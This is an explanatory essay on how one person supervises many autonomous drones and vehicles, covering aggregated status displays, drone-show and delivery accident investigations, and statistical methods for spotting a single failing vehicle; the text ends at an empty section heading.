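# What a human supervisor of many autonomous vehicles needs to be told: how mission-level status hides the failure of one vehicle

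## One supervisor, many vehicles, and what the screen reports

One person can now supervise several autonomous vehicles at once, whether aerial drones, ground robots or boats. The supervisor sets goals, watches progress and steps in when something goes wrong, while software does the moment-to-moment steering. The vehicles under one supervisor make up a fleet, whether they move as a coordinated swarm or work on separate jobs. Companies already fly fleets this way in light shows and in some delivery and inspection work that aviation authorities have approved. At one light show, over Orlando in December 2024, several drones fell.

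A supervisor usually knows the vehicles only through a screen. Much of what it shows is mission-level status, a report on the progress or health of the whole operation, such as "80% searched" or "all systems green". "80% searched" can be correct even when one vehicle has failed. That vehicle may have a dead motor or a lost radio link, or it may be in working order but doing the wrong thing, such as photographing the wrong building.

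### Three loops of control

In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, a person intermittently directs and monitors the automation that controls the machine. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, divide the control of a drone (a UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle) into three nested loops. The innermost loop, flight control, keeps the aircraft stable. The next loop, navigation, takes it from waypoint to waypoint, on time and clear of no-fly zones. The outermost loop, mission and payload management, involves watching what the camera and other sensors pick up and deciding what the aircraft should do next.

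Each outer loop depends on the ones inside it. An aircraft must be stable to follow its route, and it must follow its route to photograph its target. A person flying by hand must therefore put flying first, and has little attention left for anything else. Cummings and colleagues trace many crashes of the Predator, a US military drone with a crew of two, to violations of this order of priority.

If two people can run short of attention with one aircraft, one person supervising many has to leave the inner control loops to software. Every study that Cummings and colleagues compared had automated flight control. One person could manage four or five vehicles when software also gave some help with navigation and proposed mission decisions for the person to approve. One person could manage eight to twelve only when the software carried out its decisions unless the person vetoed them within a set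 time. These numbers come from simulators, and Cummings and colleagues used their own judgment to grade the automation in each study afterwards, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, note that health monitoring crosses all three loops, since a person or an automated system has to check that batteries, engines, sensors and radio links stay within limits. Cummings and colleagues draw health monitoring as a dashed line because the person attends to it only now and then. For someone busy with another task it becomes "a distant, secondary task". The supervisor now works in the mission loop, where faults from the other two loops tend to show last, but is still responsible for those faults. A drone whose position estimate is drifting can keep marking waypoints as complete for some time before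 anyone notices a gap in the map.

### Situation awareness and modes

Situation awareness is the standard term for knowing what is going on well enough to act. Most of the field uses a model by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. For example, the supervisor of a drone flying over a river sees that its battery is at 30% (perception), realises that the flight home against the wind needs more than that (comprehension), and expects the drone to come down in the water in four minutes unless it lands on the near bank (projection).

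A fleet supervisor can follow the mission well and still know little about the individual vehicles. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) defines situation awareness for a person guiding a robot swarm as awareness of the environment and of the swarm's actions, without specifying how much the person knows about any one robot. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, measured awareness of the mission and of the vehicles separately. Six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The experimenters froze each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots questions. Average scores on the state of the drones fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.61 with fifteen, while scores on the progress of the mission fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. The study had only six pilots and their scores varied widely, but it suggests a worrying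 pattern in which supervisors of larger fleets lose track of individual vehicles while still following the mission.

A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it behaves and responds to commands. The drones in *FleetScape* have three: automatic inspection, flight along a route that the pilot has edited, and manual control. A drone in manual control stays where the pilot leaves it, but in automatic inspection it flies on to the next wall. Mode confusion means believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. In October 2024 the New Zealand navy's survey ship *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa and sank the next day. The official inquiry found that the bridge crew had not realised that the autopilot was on. That crew had one vessel to monitor, whereas a single fleet supervisor has to keep track of every vehicle's mode. Some modes also change without any command,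 as when a drone turns for home on a low battery.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

Researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long a robot stays active and how long the person has to spend interacting with it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, put the same idea in terms of neglect time: how long a person can leave a robot alone before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the person spends on the robot at each visit. Then

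fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Suppose a supervisor takes 30 seconds to check and re-task a drone, which then works usefully for 270 seconds. The fan-out is (30 + 270) / 30 = 10. Each drone takes up a tenth of the supervisor's time, so ten drones take up all of it.

Ten drones is an upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich note that interaction effort rises as robots are added, because the person has to remember the state, modes and abilities of each. The formula also assumes that every drone works as expected between visits. With ten drones in rotation, if one fails just after the supervisor moves on, the supervisor won't look at it again for four and a half minutes unless something on the screen prompts an earlier check.

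Neglect time has another weakness, which Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge. It depends on a measure of the robot's current performance, and that measure can be badly wrong. For example, a robot may score well for moving toward its target at full speed while it is driving into a dead end. In their experiments, users frequently spotted such trouble before the robot detected it, because they were watching the robot. A supervisor of ten robots can seldom watch one that closely.

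Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, add that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the number of robots a person could handle, and their own model predicts a larger shortfall as the two times diverge. In the drone example, a supervisor who trusts the drone alone for only two minutes goes back too early and, by the same formula, has time for five drones instead of ten. One who trusts it for eight minutes leaves it idle or in trouble for three and a half minutes.

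### Why the screen carries summaries

Pilots ask for summaries even though a summary can leave out a lot. Xu and colleagues first built their interface around a three-dimensional miniature of the site, seen through a headset, with every drone in its place. Pilots who tried it also wanted stable fleet-wide summaries and compact status information, so Xu and colleagues added an overhead map and a text board. One pilot with a large fleet described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of the spread of the drones, finished surfaces, warning sounds and batteries. Another intervened only when the autopilot could not solve a problem.

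Sending the supervisor every event does not solve the problem of limited attention. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue display that showed the drones' alerts alongside messages from a software adviser. The drones raised so many alerts that most operators found the layout inconvenient, and the designers merged both kinds of message into a single colour-coded list.

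Screen space is also limited. When Porat and colleagues gave each aircraft a full form of health readings, only ten forms fit on the screen.

Radio bandwidth is the least documented of the limits. Cummings and colleagues name it among the factors that decide how many vehicles one person can control, but give no figures. In a hypothetical fleet of twenty drones, if each sends thirteen readings ten times a second, the link has to carry 2,600 values a second. If each drone instead merges its readings into one status code and sends that once a second, the link carries 20. But a supervisor who doubts a green icon then can't open it to see the readings, as they could if the ground station received them all and merged them only for the screen.

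### Three forms of aggregated feedback

Aggregated feedback merges many readings into one, and it can do so in three directions.

Combining the status of all the vehicles gives a line such as "Fleet: 92% of waypoints on schedule". One stalled drone in twelve barely changes the figure, and the line does not show which drone has stalled.

A display can merge the properties of one vehicle into a single status such as "Drone 7: OK", which covers battery, engine, link, position and whatever else the designer included. Porat and colleagues built displays of this kind in stages for five experienced military drone operators. They first grouped twelve health readings per aircraft into four categories, each marked as intact, warning or fault. They then replaced the four marks with a single icon per aircraft on the map, which the operator could click for details. Detection stayed fast, averaging about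 five seconds for most faults, and the operators could supervise 15 to 17 aircraft.

That result is evidence against the claim that merging always hides failures. But the same five people used every version of the display, at least a month apart, so practice may explain part of their performance, and monitoring health was their only task. More importantly, the displays merged readings only within each aircraft, and every aircraft kept its own icon.

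Merging readings over time produces a line such as "Drone 7: average link quality, last 10 minutes: good". The screen can show this line even if the link worked well for nine minutes and dropped out in the tenth. A graph of the same readings would show the drop.

### Three ways to miss a failure

Suppose the camera on drone 7 in a search fleet has frozen, but the drone still flies its route correctly. The supervisor can miss the failure in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

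Information about a vehicle's failure may never reach the screen. If the software counts ground as searched once a drone has flown over it, a drone with a failed camera still raises the progress figure, and no fault appears. Closer attention from the supervisor would not help, because an engineer has to add the missing check, message or display field. Even a long list of health readings may omit the one that matters. *SwarmNxt* (2026) describes an open-source platform for fast drone swarms, with a dashboard that tracks battery voltage, communication delay and whether the software modules are running. All of these could be normal for a drone that is filming the wrong wall. To catch that error, someone has to compare where the drone is with where it should be, using the platform's separate view of positions and planned paths.

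A supervisor can also miss a fault that is shown on the screen, as when an amber mark appears beside drone 7 while the supervisor is re-routing drone 3. In Endsley's terms, this is a failure of perception, although the data were available. The operators in the study by Porat and colleagues had this problem at first. They had numerical readings for five aircraft, could view only one aircraft at a time, and checked each value against a paper list of permitted ranges. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and how soon they found a fault depended on its position on the form. Porat and colleagues then put an intact, warning or fault mark beside each value and showed all the forms together. With the same readings, operators now caught most faults early, after five seconds on average.

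Finally, the supervisor may notice the fault but not understand it or not act in time. "Drone 7: payload warning" could mean a frozen camera, a full memory card or a dirty lens, and only some of those call for searching the ground again. The marks that let Porat's operators detect faults within seconds did not help them find the source, which still took 13 minutes on average. A graph of each reading over time brought that below five minutes in 95% of cases, but diagnosis took so much of the operators' attention that they could supervise only ten aircraft. Even five minutes would be too long for the drone over the river, which has only four minutes.

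## Accident reports from drone fleets

Real accidents are harder to sort into the three ways of missing a failure than the made-up case of the search drone with the frozen camera, because investigators can usually work out where each aircraft flew but less often what its supervisor saw. Since 2023, they have opened investigations into at least four fleet accidents: three at light shows in Melbourne, Orlando and Sydney, and one involving two delivery flights in Arizona. The Melbourne investigation has the most complete record because the pilot had recorded the screen.

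### Orlando, December 2024

On 21 December 2024 the company Sky Elements flew a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, with 500 drones of about a kilogram each. The remote pilot in command supervised the fleet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the launch preparations. About five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime, and then rebooted the whole fleet to bring it to "show ready" mode. After the reboot, all systems showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. The crew then armed the rest and started the countdown.

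The drones were supposed to rise in even layers but did not. As they moved to form the first picture, some collided and fell, and one flew toward the audience and seriously injured a child. It emerged only afterwards that nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths and that the centre of the show was misaligned. The aircraft logs showed that the whole show was also rotated 7° from its intended heading.

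The crew's screen identified the two drones with a problem, whereas a fleet average would have shown only that 99.6% were ready. But the 498 drones that showed green included some that lacked their final flight paths. The NTSB does not define "green", but it probably meant that a drone was connected and that its own systems were ready to fly. If so, the display aggregated feedback within each vehicle but left out what mattered most, whether the drone had its final flight path. The five drones that rejected their launch data may have been an early sign of the missing file, but the NTSB does not connect the two.

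The agency published its final report on 15 September 2026, and press accounts focused more on the settings. The radio station WDBO reports in *NTSB* (2026) that someone had entered a centre point about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths and several crossed during takeoff. The errors in position and heading moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The NTSB said the probable cause was the pilot's failure to centre the show over the launch site. WDBO does not mention the unsent file, so the file's part in the final findings is unclear.

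A wrong centre is harder to catch than a missing file. Comparing each drone's position with its planned path would not have revealed the error, because a drone that followed the wrong plan exactly would show no deviation. To find the error, someone has to compare the plan with the grid of drones on the ground. Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to do that.

The final report does give one detail about individual drones. When the crew adjusted the show's centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. WDBO does not say whether the other two were the pair that the crew removed before launch. If they were not, two drones flew with a different centre from the rest, and comparing the centre across the fleet would have revealed them.

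Judging by the green status, the screen seems to have shown nothing about the unsent file or the missing updates. The outdated setting for the geofence, the virtual boundary that keeps drones away from the crowd, may have been visible. Twelve days before the show, the company had cut the standard buffer around the flight area from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still held the old value. Anyone who opened that setting could presumably have read it, but nobody noticed.

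The pilot noticed the failure after takeoff but had no good response. He watched the remaining drones by eye and through their telemetry. He judged it safest to let the show run, because of the steps needed to pause it, the difficulty of recovering drones in mid-air, and the paths they were due to fly. The rest of the fleet finished the show and landed. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) adds that he had lost control of 43 drones, and that the one that hit the child was in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 42 metres and hovered briefly before it came down. An alert at the moment of collision would have given the pilot only seconds to act on a failure he could already see.

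He had worked about 300 shows. He told investigators that another five to ten minutes and one more pass through his checklist might have prevented the accident. Sky Elements now locks the flight settings and requires two certified pilots at every show, a signed checklist and independent verification of the show's parameters. Most of these changes add a check by a second person, which the green status did not have.

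### Tolleson, October 2025

On 1 October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. Amazon's ground crews scan the rooftops around the delivery centre for obstacles twice a day. The morning scan, at about 06:58, was too early to find the crane, which went up between 07:30 and 08:00 (Unmanned Airspace, *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*). The planned route ran about 60 metres above the ground, roughly the height of the crane.

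NTSB Reports, an independent website that republishes the agency's files, gives the times for both flights.

| | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| Activated | 09:24:40 | 09:40:10 |
| Left the delivery centre | 09:47:24 | 09:56:25 |
| Turned east toward the crane | 09:48:08 | 09:57:30 |
| Data or contact ended | 09:49:03 | 09:58:08 |

The second drone took off 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data stopped. It flew for 1 minute and 43 seconds, so the two losses were 9 minutes and 5 seconds apart. According to NTSB Reports, it dropped from about 60 metres to about 18 in its last four seconds.

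The published facts don't show whether a supervisor overlooked a lost drone for seven minutes. They leave out what Amazon's staff had on their screens, whether one person was responsible for both drones, and whether a person or a program released the second. The time 09:49:03 marks the end of the data that investigators downloaded after recovering the drone, and the ground station may have registered the loss then or some time later.

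All three ways of missing a failure fit the timeline. The ground system may not have reported the loss until the second drone was on its way. It may have shown a lost link that nobody noticed. Or someone may have noticed, taken it for a radio dropout or a fault in that one drone, and seen no reason to hold the next. The crane operator knew a drone had hit the crane, and he had stopped work and was assessing the strike when the second one arrived, but nothing published shows whether he had contacted Amazon by then. In August 2026 both files were still factual reports, with no probable cause.

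As far as the record shows, both drones were in working order until they reached the crane, so the second drone's status could correctly have been green throughout its flight. A list of vehicle health readings would not show that this flight was dangerous because of what had happened to another drone on the same route. A supervisor who sees "Drone 1: link lost" beside "Drone 2: OK" still has to connect the two. Software could do this by holding every launch on a route where a drone has just lost its link, although each false alarm would then stop deliveries.

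### Melbourne, July 2023

On 14 July 2023, a crew of two launched 500 light-show drones over Victoria Harbour, in Melbourne's Docklands district, and lost 427 of them in the water. The operator's manual called for the second pilot, although the operator had approval to fly up to 1,050 drones with one pilot, according to a briefing from Australia's Department of Infrastructure, Transport, Regional Development, Communications and the Arts. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report is *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*. The bureau's investigators could replay what the pilot's screen had shown.

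Wind caused the accident. The drones could cope with wind speeds of up to 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 at ground level, and the pilot said the wind would probably be stronger higher up. The wind exceeded the drones' limit within ten seconds of the first reading from the air, and passed twice the limit as they climbed toward the show area. Drones drifted, collided and crossed the geofence, and most of them came down in the harbour.

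The ground station calculated the wind speed from the drones' tilt and motor speed and showed it in the upper right corner of the screen throughout. Neither pilot knew that the readout existed. A software update had added it a few months earlier, and the crew had no formal training on the update. The software gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. The pilot said afterwards that he or she would probably have ended the show on seeing the wind speed. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active alert, and the manufacturer replied that it was considering one.

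Each drone with an error had its own box on the display, showing its number, the error, its current mode and a colour for the response required. Fifteen seconds after the first takeoff, 45 drones had a box, and half a minute later another 78 did. Most of these errors meant that a drone was out of position, and one error code meant it was out by more than 0.8 metres. The position errors were blue, the colour for monitoring only. Under the procedure, pilots were to step in only if the distance kept growing.

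So the pilot had plenty of accurate information about individual drones but wasn't told what was wrong with all of them. Only the highest wind speed met by any drone in the swarm would have explained the boxes, and that figure is an aggregate. Unlike an average, a maximum can clearly show a strong gust that only one drone meets. The Melbourne accident is therefore evidence against any rule that a supervisor should see only data for individual vehicles.

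The first errors appeared only about half a minute before the swarm automatically set off for the show area. Thirty-two seconds after the drones set off, the pilot tried to hold them all in place, but had not selected which drones the command was for. A second attempt five seconds later worked. Bringing the whole swarm home at once was a poor alternative because the drones cannot sense each other and many would have collided.

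Then the mode display stopped matching what the drones were doing. In loiter mode, a drone holds its position and height. Most of the drones showed L (for loiter) on the display until the ground station lost contact with them, but they were sinking because their motors no longer had enough power to hold them up. The L gave the correct mode but did not show whether the drone could carry it out. A status window also covered the map, so the pilot could not follow the drones' positions there. The ATSB does not claim that the L misled anyone, and the pilot could see drones colliding over the harbour, but a supervisor who could not see the fleet would have had to rely on the L alone.

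### Sydney, May 2026

The drone show at the Vivid Sydney festival used up to 1,000 drones. On 25 May 2026, 89 of them came down in and around Cockle Bay, some in the water and some on a marina. Nobody was hurt. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year. It initially classed the accident partly as a datalink occurrence, meaning one that involves the radio connection to the drones. The bureau assigned this filing label while still collecting evidence.

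For now the only account of what failed comes from the operator, SkyMagic, whose statement appears in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*. SkyMagic said an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after takeoff made the drones' positions less accurate, and a number of them started their failsafe landing, the automatic descent programmed for such a case. The pilots immediately sent a stop command that held the fleet still in the air, assessed the problem, and then ordered the unaffected drones home. SkyMagic also said that no drone had crossed the safety boundary. A harbour worker disputed that in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*, saying that the drones looked well outside their flying zones and that one fell within metres of people he was with.

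SkyMagic did not describe the pilots' screens. The pilots sent a stop command, so they had noticed something, but they may have seen it on a display or by looking up. If the company's account is right, the failure was visible and the pilots noticed it, but they may have needed time to understand it. A witness quoted in *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (Tomlin, 2026) saw the drones flash in several colours and then hang still for about five minutes before they flew back. The crew could have spent those minutes working out which drones still had a reliable position, or waiting for a radio link to return. The pause could also have been deliberate and sensible.

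A supervisor may also have been able to do little. According to SkyMagic, the drones that came down were carrying out a programmed response, and a drone that has begun to land over water is lost unless someone can override the landing. The final report should address whether the pilots could do so and whether their screens showed which drones were about to land.

### What accident files cannot settle

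Four accidents are a very small sample, and three of them happened at light shows. Unlike in most fleet work, the pilots at a light show stand within sight of the drones and the flight plan is fixed in advance. In all three shows, a wrong setting, strong wind or a radio problem also affected many drones at once. None of the four accidents is a clear example of one vehicle failing while the summary status looked normal. Tolleson comes closest, but what the display showed there is unknown. The crash of a Predator near Nogales, Arizona, has a full official report, but that crew was flying a single aircraft.

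The files also draw on different evidence. The NTSB did not travel to the scene in Orlando, and its preliminary account relies heavily on what the pilot and the company told it. The recording from Melbourne is much better evidence, but it shows only what was on the screen, not where the pilot was looking.

Hindsight is a problem in all of these accident reports, because investigators know which reading turned out to matter. In Melbourne the pilot had 45 blue boxes, a procedure that said to monitor them, and 32 earlier shows and training flights to judge by. On another night a gust might have passed and the boxes might have cleared. The pilot's later statement about ending the show is no doubt sincere, but the pilot made it knowing what the wind had done. The same goes for the checklist in Orlando.

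Accident files also leave out the failures that somebody caught, unless an accident followed. The two drones that the Orlando crew removed were a success for the display, but they are on record only because the show went wrong minutes later. The night before the Melbourne accident, the same pilot noticed that the wind was over the limit and cut a test flight down to a brief low hover with ten drones. The ATSB's report includes this only because of the accident the next day.

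Without those cases, nobody can work out how often a given display fails its supervisor. Suppose nine out of ten fleet accidents happened under a display that mostly shows mission-level status. If nine out of ten fleets use such a display, and fly as often as the rest, we would expect the same figure even if the display made no difference.

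## Theory: how a summary hides one vehicle

Simple reasoning and arithmetic can show when a summary would hide a failed vehicle, although accident files cannot show how often this happens. A summary can hide the failure in three ways. Software on the vehicle may correct for a fault so well that the readings stay normal. Averaging over the fleet may make the fault's effect too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. Or the other vehicles may take over the failed one's work, so that the mission continues almost as planned.

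### Compensation: correcting for a fault until no power is left

An autopilot controls a drone's height by feedback: it measures the height, compares it with the target, and adjusts the motor power to remove the difference. Suppose a hovering drone normally runs each motor at 60% of full power, and one motor starts to wear out. For simplicity, assume thrust is proportional to power. When the motor has lost a quarter of its strength, the autopilot has to run it at 80% to get the same lift. When it has lost 40%, the autopilot has to run it at 100%, and any further wear will make the drone sink. A display that checks only height would still show green at that point, because the height has stayed correct throughout.

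*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in process plants. Bainbridge wrote that sudden, complete failures are fairly easy to identify, but automatic control can "camouflage" a gradual failure by counteracting each change, so no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She concluded that the automatic system should also monitor the variables for unusual movement. For the worn motor, the variable to monitor is the power setting, which climbs from 60% to 100% while the height stays the same. She also objected to machines that degrade gracefully, because gradual decline makes failures harder to spot, and argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

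Drone engineers often aim for the opposite, with good reason, since a drone that fails obviously may fall on someone. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, simulated a controller that estimates faults in a drone's motors and sensors and uses the estimates to restore normal flight. *Nonlinear MPC with Motor Failure Identification and Recovery* (2020) tested a real six-rotor drone, whose software identified a motor failure in flight, kept control of the heading and brought the heading error back to zero.

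In both designs the drone already estimates its own fault, and an engineer could send that estimate to the supervisor as well as using it for control. The estimate would sometimes be wrong, because large outside disturbances can cause false detections, as *Nonlinear MPC* warns. A strong gust, for example, might look like a failing motor. But the corrections can also be informative. In Melbourne, the ground station worked out the wind speed from how strongly the drones' autopilots were correcting.

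### Norman's three cases

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, agreed that automation can mask a fault but blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation. He based this on three aviation cases, which support it to different degrees.

In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. Norman writes that the autopilot compensated for the slow loss of power until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to find the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet. But according to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the crew knew about the engine almost at once. The flight engineer saw that it did not respond to the throttle and soon told the captain that it had flamed out.

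The captain missed how much correction the autopilot needed to hold the wings level. It could not use the rudder, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left, to almost 23 degrees. The captain was watching the falling airspeed and did not regularly check the wheel. For most of the 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he switched the autopilot off, the other instruments gave him little sign of the problem. The heading drifted by about 4 degrees. The attitude indicator showed a steep bank only near the end, and he missed that too.

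The crew knew about the broken engine, but the autopilot masked how little control was left. A fleet supervisor could be in the same position with a drone marked "motor 3 weak", because the label doesn't show whether motor 3 is running at 70% or 99%.

Norman's second case, which involves no automation, is the June 1979 crash of a small Air New England airliner on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The captain was killed. The first officer had told him that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied. He was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. Norman describes the captain as incapacitated, possibly already dead from a heart attack. But according to the Aviation Safety Network, the investigators believed that the captain's physical condition had seriously impaired him but could not establish it conclusively.

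Norman also describes a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated while flying an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

The Cape Cod crash supports Norman's claim that people can lose track of a failing controller without any automation. It isn't evidence of masking, since nobody was compensating for the failure and the first officer could see the aircraft's steep descent. The captain was usually silent, so his silence didn't warn the first officer that anything was wrong. A fleet supervisor has the same problem with a drone that transmits only to report a fault, because a drone with a dead radio is as silent as a healthy one.

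The clearest case of masking is a fuel leak that a captain voluntarily reported to NASA in 1987. At 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that one tank was losing fuel although all three engines were drawing on another. While he went to look at the wing from a cabin window, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot. The aircraft then began to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for a growing imbalance, which had reached about 900 kg. All three men could have seen the wheel turning, but none did until after the second officer noticed the fuel discrepancy.

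Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the incident report. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a clue in plain view can still be a poor warning. A fleet supervisor doesn't have even that clue, because the motor settings stay on the drone unless someone has arranged to send them.

### Would more feedback be enough?

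Norman imagines a captain handing control first to an autopilot and then to a first officer. The first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would look into it. For Norman, the only difference is that the autopilot makes no such remark. His own Cape Cod case shows that human crews don't always have such conversations, but his point about the autopilot still holds.

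He admits that the remark is hard to automate. Any competent programmer could write a check for excessive wheel movement or a falling fuel level, but the next problem will involve a different system, and nobody knew how to solve the general case. Designers also have little incentive to try, because the automation works well without reporting what it is doing.

More feedback may not be enough. Bainbridge points out that people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so they would miss some of the extra feedback. Thirty-four years after her paper, Strauch wrote a tribute with the same title, *Ironies of Automation*, and judged that the problems Bainbridge had raised were still unsolved.

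A fleet can also send too many messages. If twenty drones each sent one helpful message every five minutes, they would interrupt the supervisor every 15 seconds on average. Norman himself complained of automation that nags like a back-seat driver, and he was thinking of a single aircraft. Someone has to decide which deviations are worth reporting, which is largely a statistical question.

### Dilution: one fault in an average of twenty

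Suppose that 20 drones each report how far they are above their planned height. Small, independent random errors make each reading vary around zero with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 metres. A fault that the autopilot does not correct then makes one drone fly δ = 0.3 metres too high.

On that drone's own reading, the fault stands out by δ/σ = 0.3/0.1 = 3 standard deviations. In the average over all N drones it stands out much less. The average rises by only δ/N, because the other drones have not moved. Its random error shrinks as well, since the errors partly cancel, but only to σ/√N. Dividing one by the other gives

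(δ/N) / (σ/√N) = δ / (σ√N).

For 20 drones this is 0.3 / (0.1 × 4.47) = 0.67. The average has risen by 1.5 centimetres, which is less than its ordinary noise of 2.2 centimetres.

To be compared fairly, the two methods must have the same rate of false alarms. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the software raises an alarm whenever any drone is more than 0.3 metres too high, each healthy drone causes a false alarm in about 0.135% of checks, and a healthy fleet of 20 causes one in about 2.7%. The faulty drone is above the limit half the time, so each check has about a 50% chance of catching it.

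The average produces false alarms in the same 2.7% of checks if its limit is 4.3 centimetres. The fault pushes it over that limit in only about 10% of checks. If the errors are also independent from one check to the next, the software takes two checks on average to catch the fault when it monitors each drone, and between nine and ten when it monitors the average.

Larger faults are easier to detect in an average. A drone 2 metres too high would raise the average of 20 drones by 4.5 standard deviations, which the software would almost certainly catch. In a light show with 500 drones, the same error would raise the average by only 0.9 standard deviations. Even when the average triggers an alarm, it doesn't identify the faulty drone. *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (2026) detects changes from a sum over many data streams and leaves identifying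 the changed streams to future work.

### The price of watching each vehicle

Checking every drone separately means more chances for a false alarm. If each check of a drone has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across 20 drones is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If all 20 are checked every ten seconds, the supervisor would get a false alarm roughly once a minute and might soon start to ignore the alarms.

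Raising the limits reduces false alarms but also makes real faults harder to detect. To bring the fleet's false-alarm rate back down to 1%, each drone's limit has to rise from 2.3 standard deviations to 3.3. The chance of catching the faulty drone at each check then falls from 75% to 39%. Factory engineers face the same trade-off when one machine has many parallel outputs. *Monitoring multiple stream processes* (2008) notes that a single chart for all the outputs makes a change in one of them hard to detect, while separate charts are practical only when there are few outputs.

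Waiting a little longer can recover some of the sensitivity lost by raising the limits. If the software averages n successive readings from the same drone, a lasting fault stands out by δ√n/σ, so averaging four readings doubles that figure from 3 to 6. Averaging across vehicles, by contrast, makes a lasting fault harder to detect. Both kinds of averaging dilute a brief fault, such as a radio link that drops out for one minute in ten.

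A common tool for detecting lasting faults is the CUSUM (cumulative sum), a running total that rises with each reading that is too high and falls with each one that is not, but never drops below zero. A small, lasting shift builds up in this total even when many single readings look normal. In an example from *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021), a CUSUM detected a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation after 51 readings.

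Watson and colleagues also ran a CUSUM on each of ten sensors and compared two ways of combining the totals at the same false-alarm rate. The largest total detected a change sooner when one or two sensors were affected, and the average did when three or more were. A designer should therefore prefer the largest total for detecting single failures and the average for detecting conditions that can affect many vehicles at once, such as weather.

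Using the largest value also saves radio bandwidth. As *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) points out, each sensor can compare its own reading with the limit and report only readings above it. For drones, this brings back the problem of the silent captain, unless each drone also sends a regular signal to show that it is still there.

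Statisticians have designed other summaries for changes that affect only a few data streams. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) filters out the streams that look unchanged before adding up the rest. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) measures how unlikely each stream's reading would be if nothing had changed, combines the results into one figure, and can then list the suspect streams. So a single figure for the whole fleet doesn't have to hide one faulty vehicle. An ordinary average hides it because it gives every healthy vehicle as much weight as the faulty one.

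### When the wind moves every drone

The derivation assumed independent errors, but a gust of wind can lift many drones together. Suppose this shared movement has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, five times that of each drone's independent error. A single drone's reading then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51 metres, so the 0.3-metre fault shifts the faulty drone's own reading by only 0.59 standard deviations. It shifts the average by only 0.03 standard deviations, because averaging does not cancel the shared movement.

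The software can solve this by comparing the drones with one another. Subtracting the fleet average from each reading removes the effect of the wind and leaves 19/20 of the fault. The fault then stands out by 2.92 standard deviations, almost as much as the original 3.

Epprecht, Barbosa and Simões (2011) proposed this method in *SPC of multiple stream processes* for factories, where one machine may fill many bottles at once through separate heads. They simulated 20 such streams, with false alarms about once in 370 checks, and shifted one stream by three standard deviations. Watching for the largest difference from the average caught the shift after a mean of 5.3 checks. An older method, which watches the range between the highest and lowest streams, took 7.3. Neither method worked well for a shift of one standard deviation, which took more than 200 checks to catch.

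A faulty drone drags the average slightly towards itself, which makes healthy drones look a little faulty, but Epprecht and colleagues found that the chance of an alarm on healthy streams alone stayed below 1% per check.

Comparison among vehicles fails when the whole fleet has the same problem. In Melbourne the wind was too strong for all the drones, and subtracting the fleet average would have removed much of the evidence of that problem. Epprecht and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a separate chart of the average. Comparison also requires the vehicles to be doing similar work, because a drone flying into the wind uses its battery faster than one flying with it, even when neither has a fault.

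### Redistribution: nineteen drones do the work of twenty

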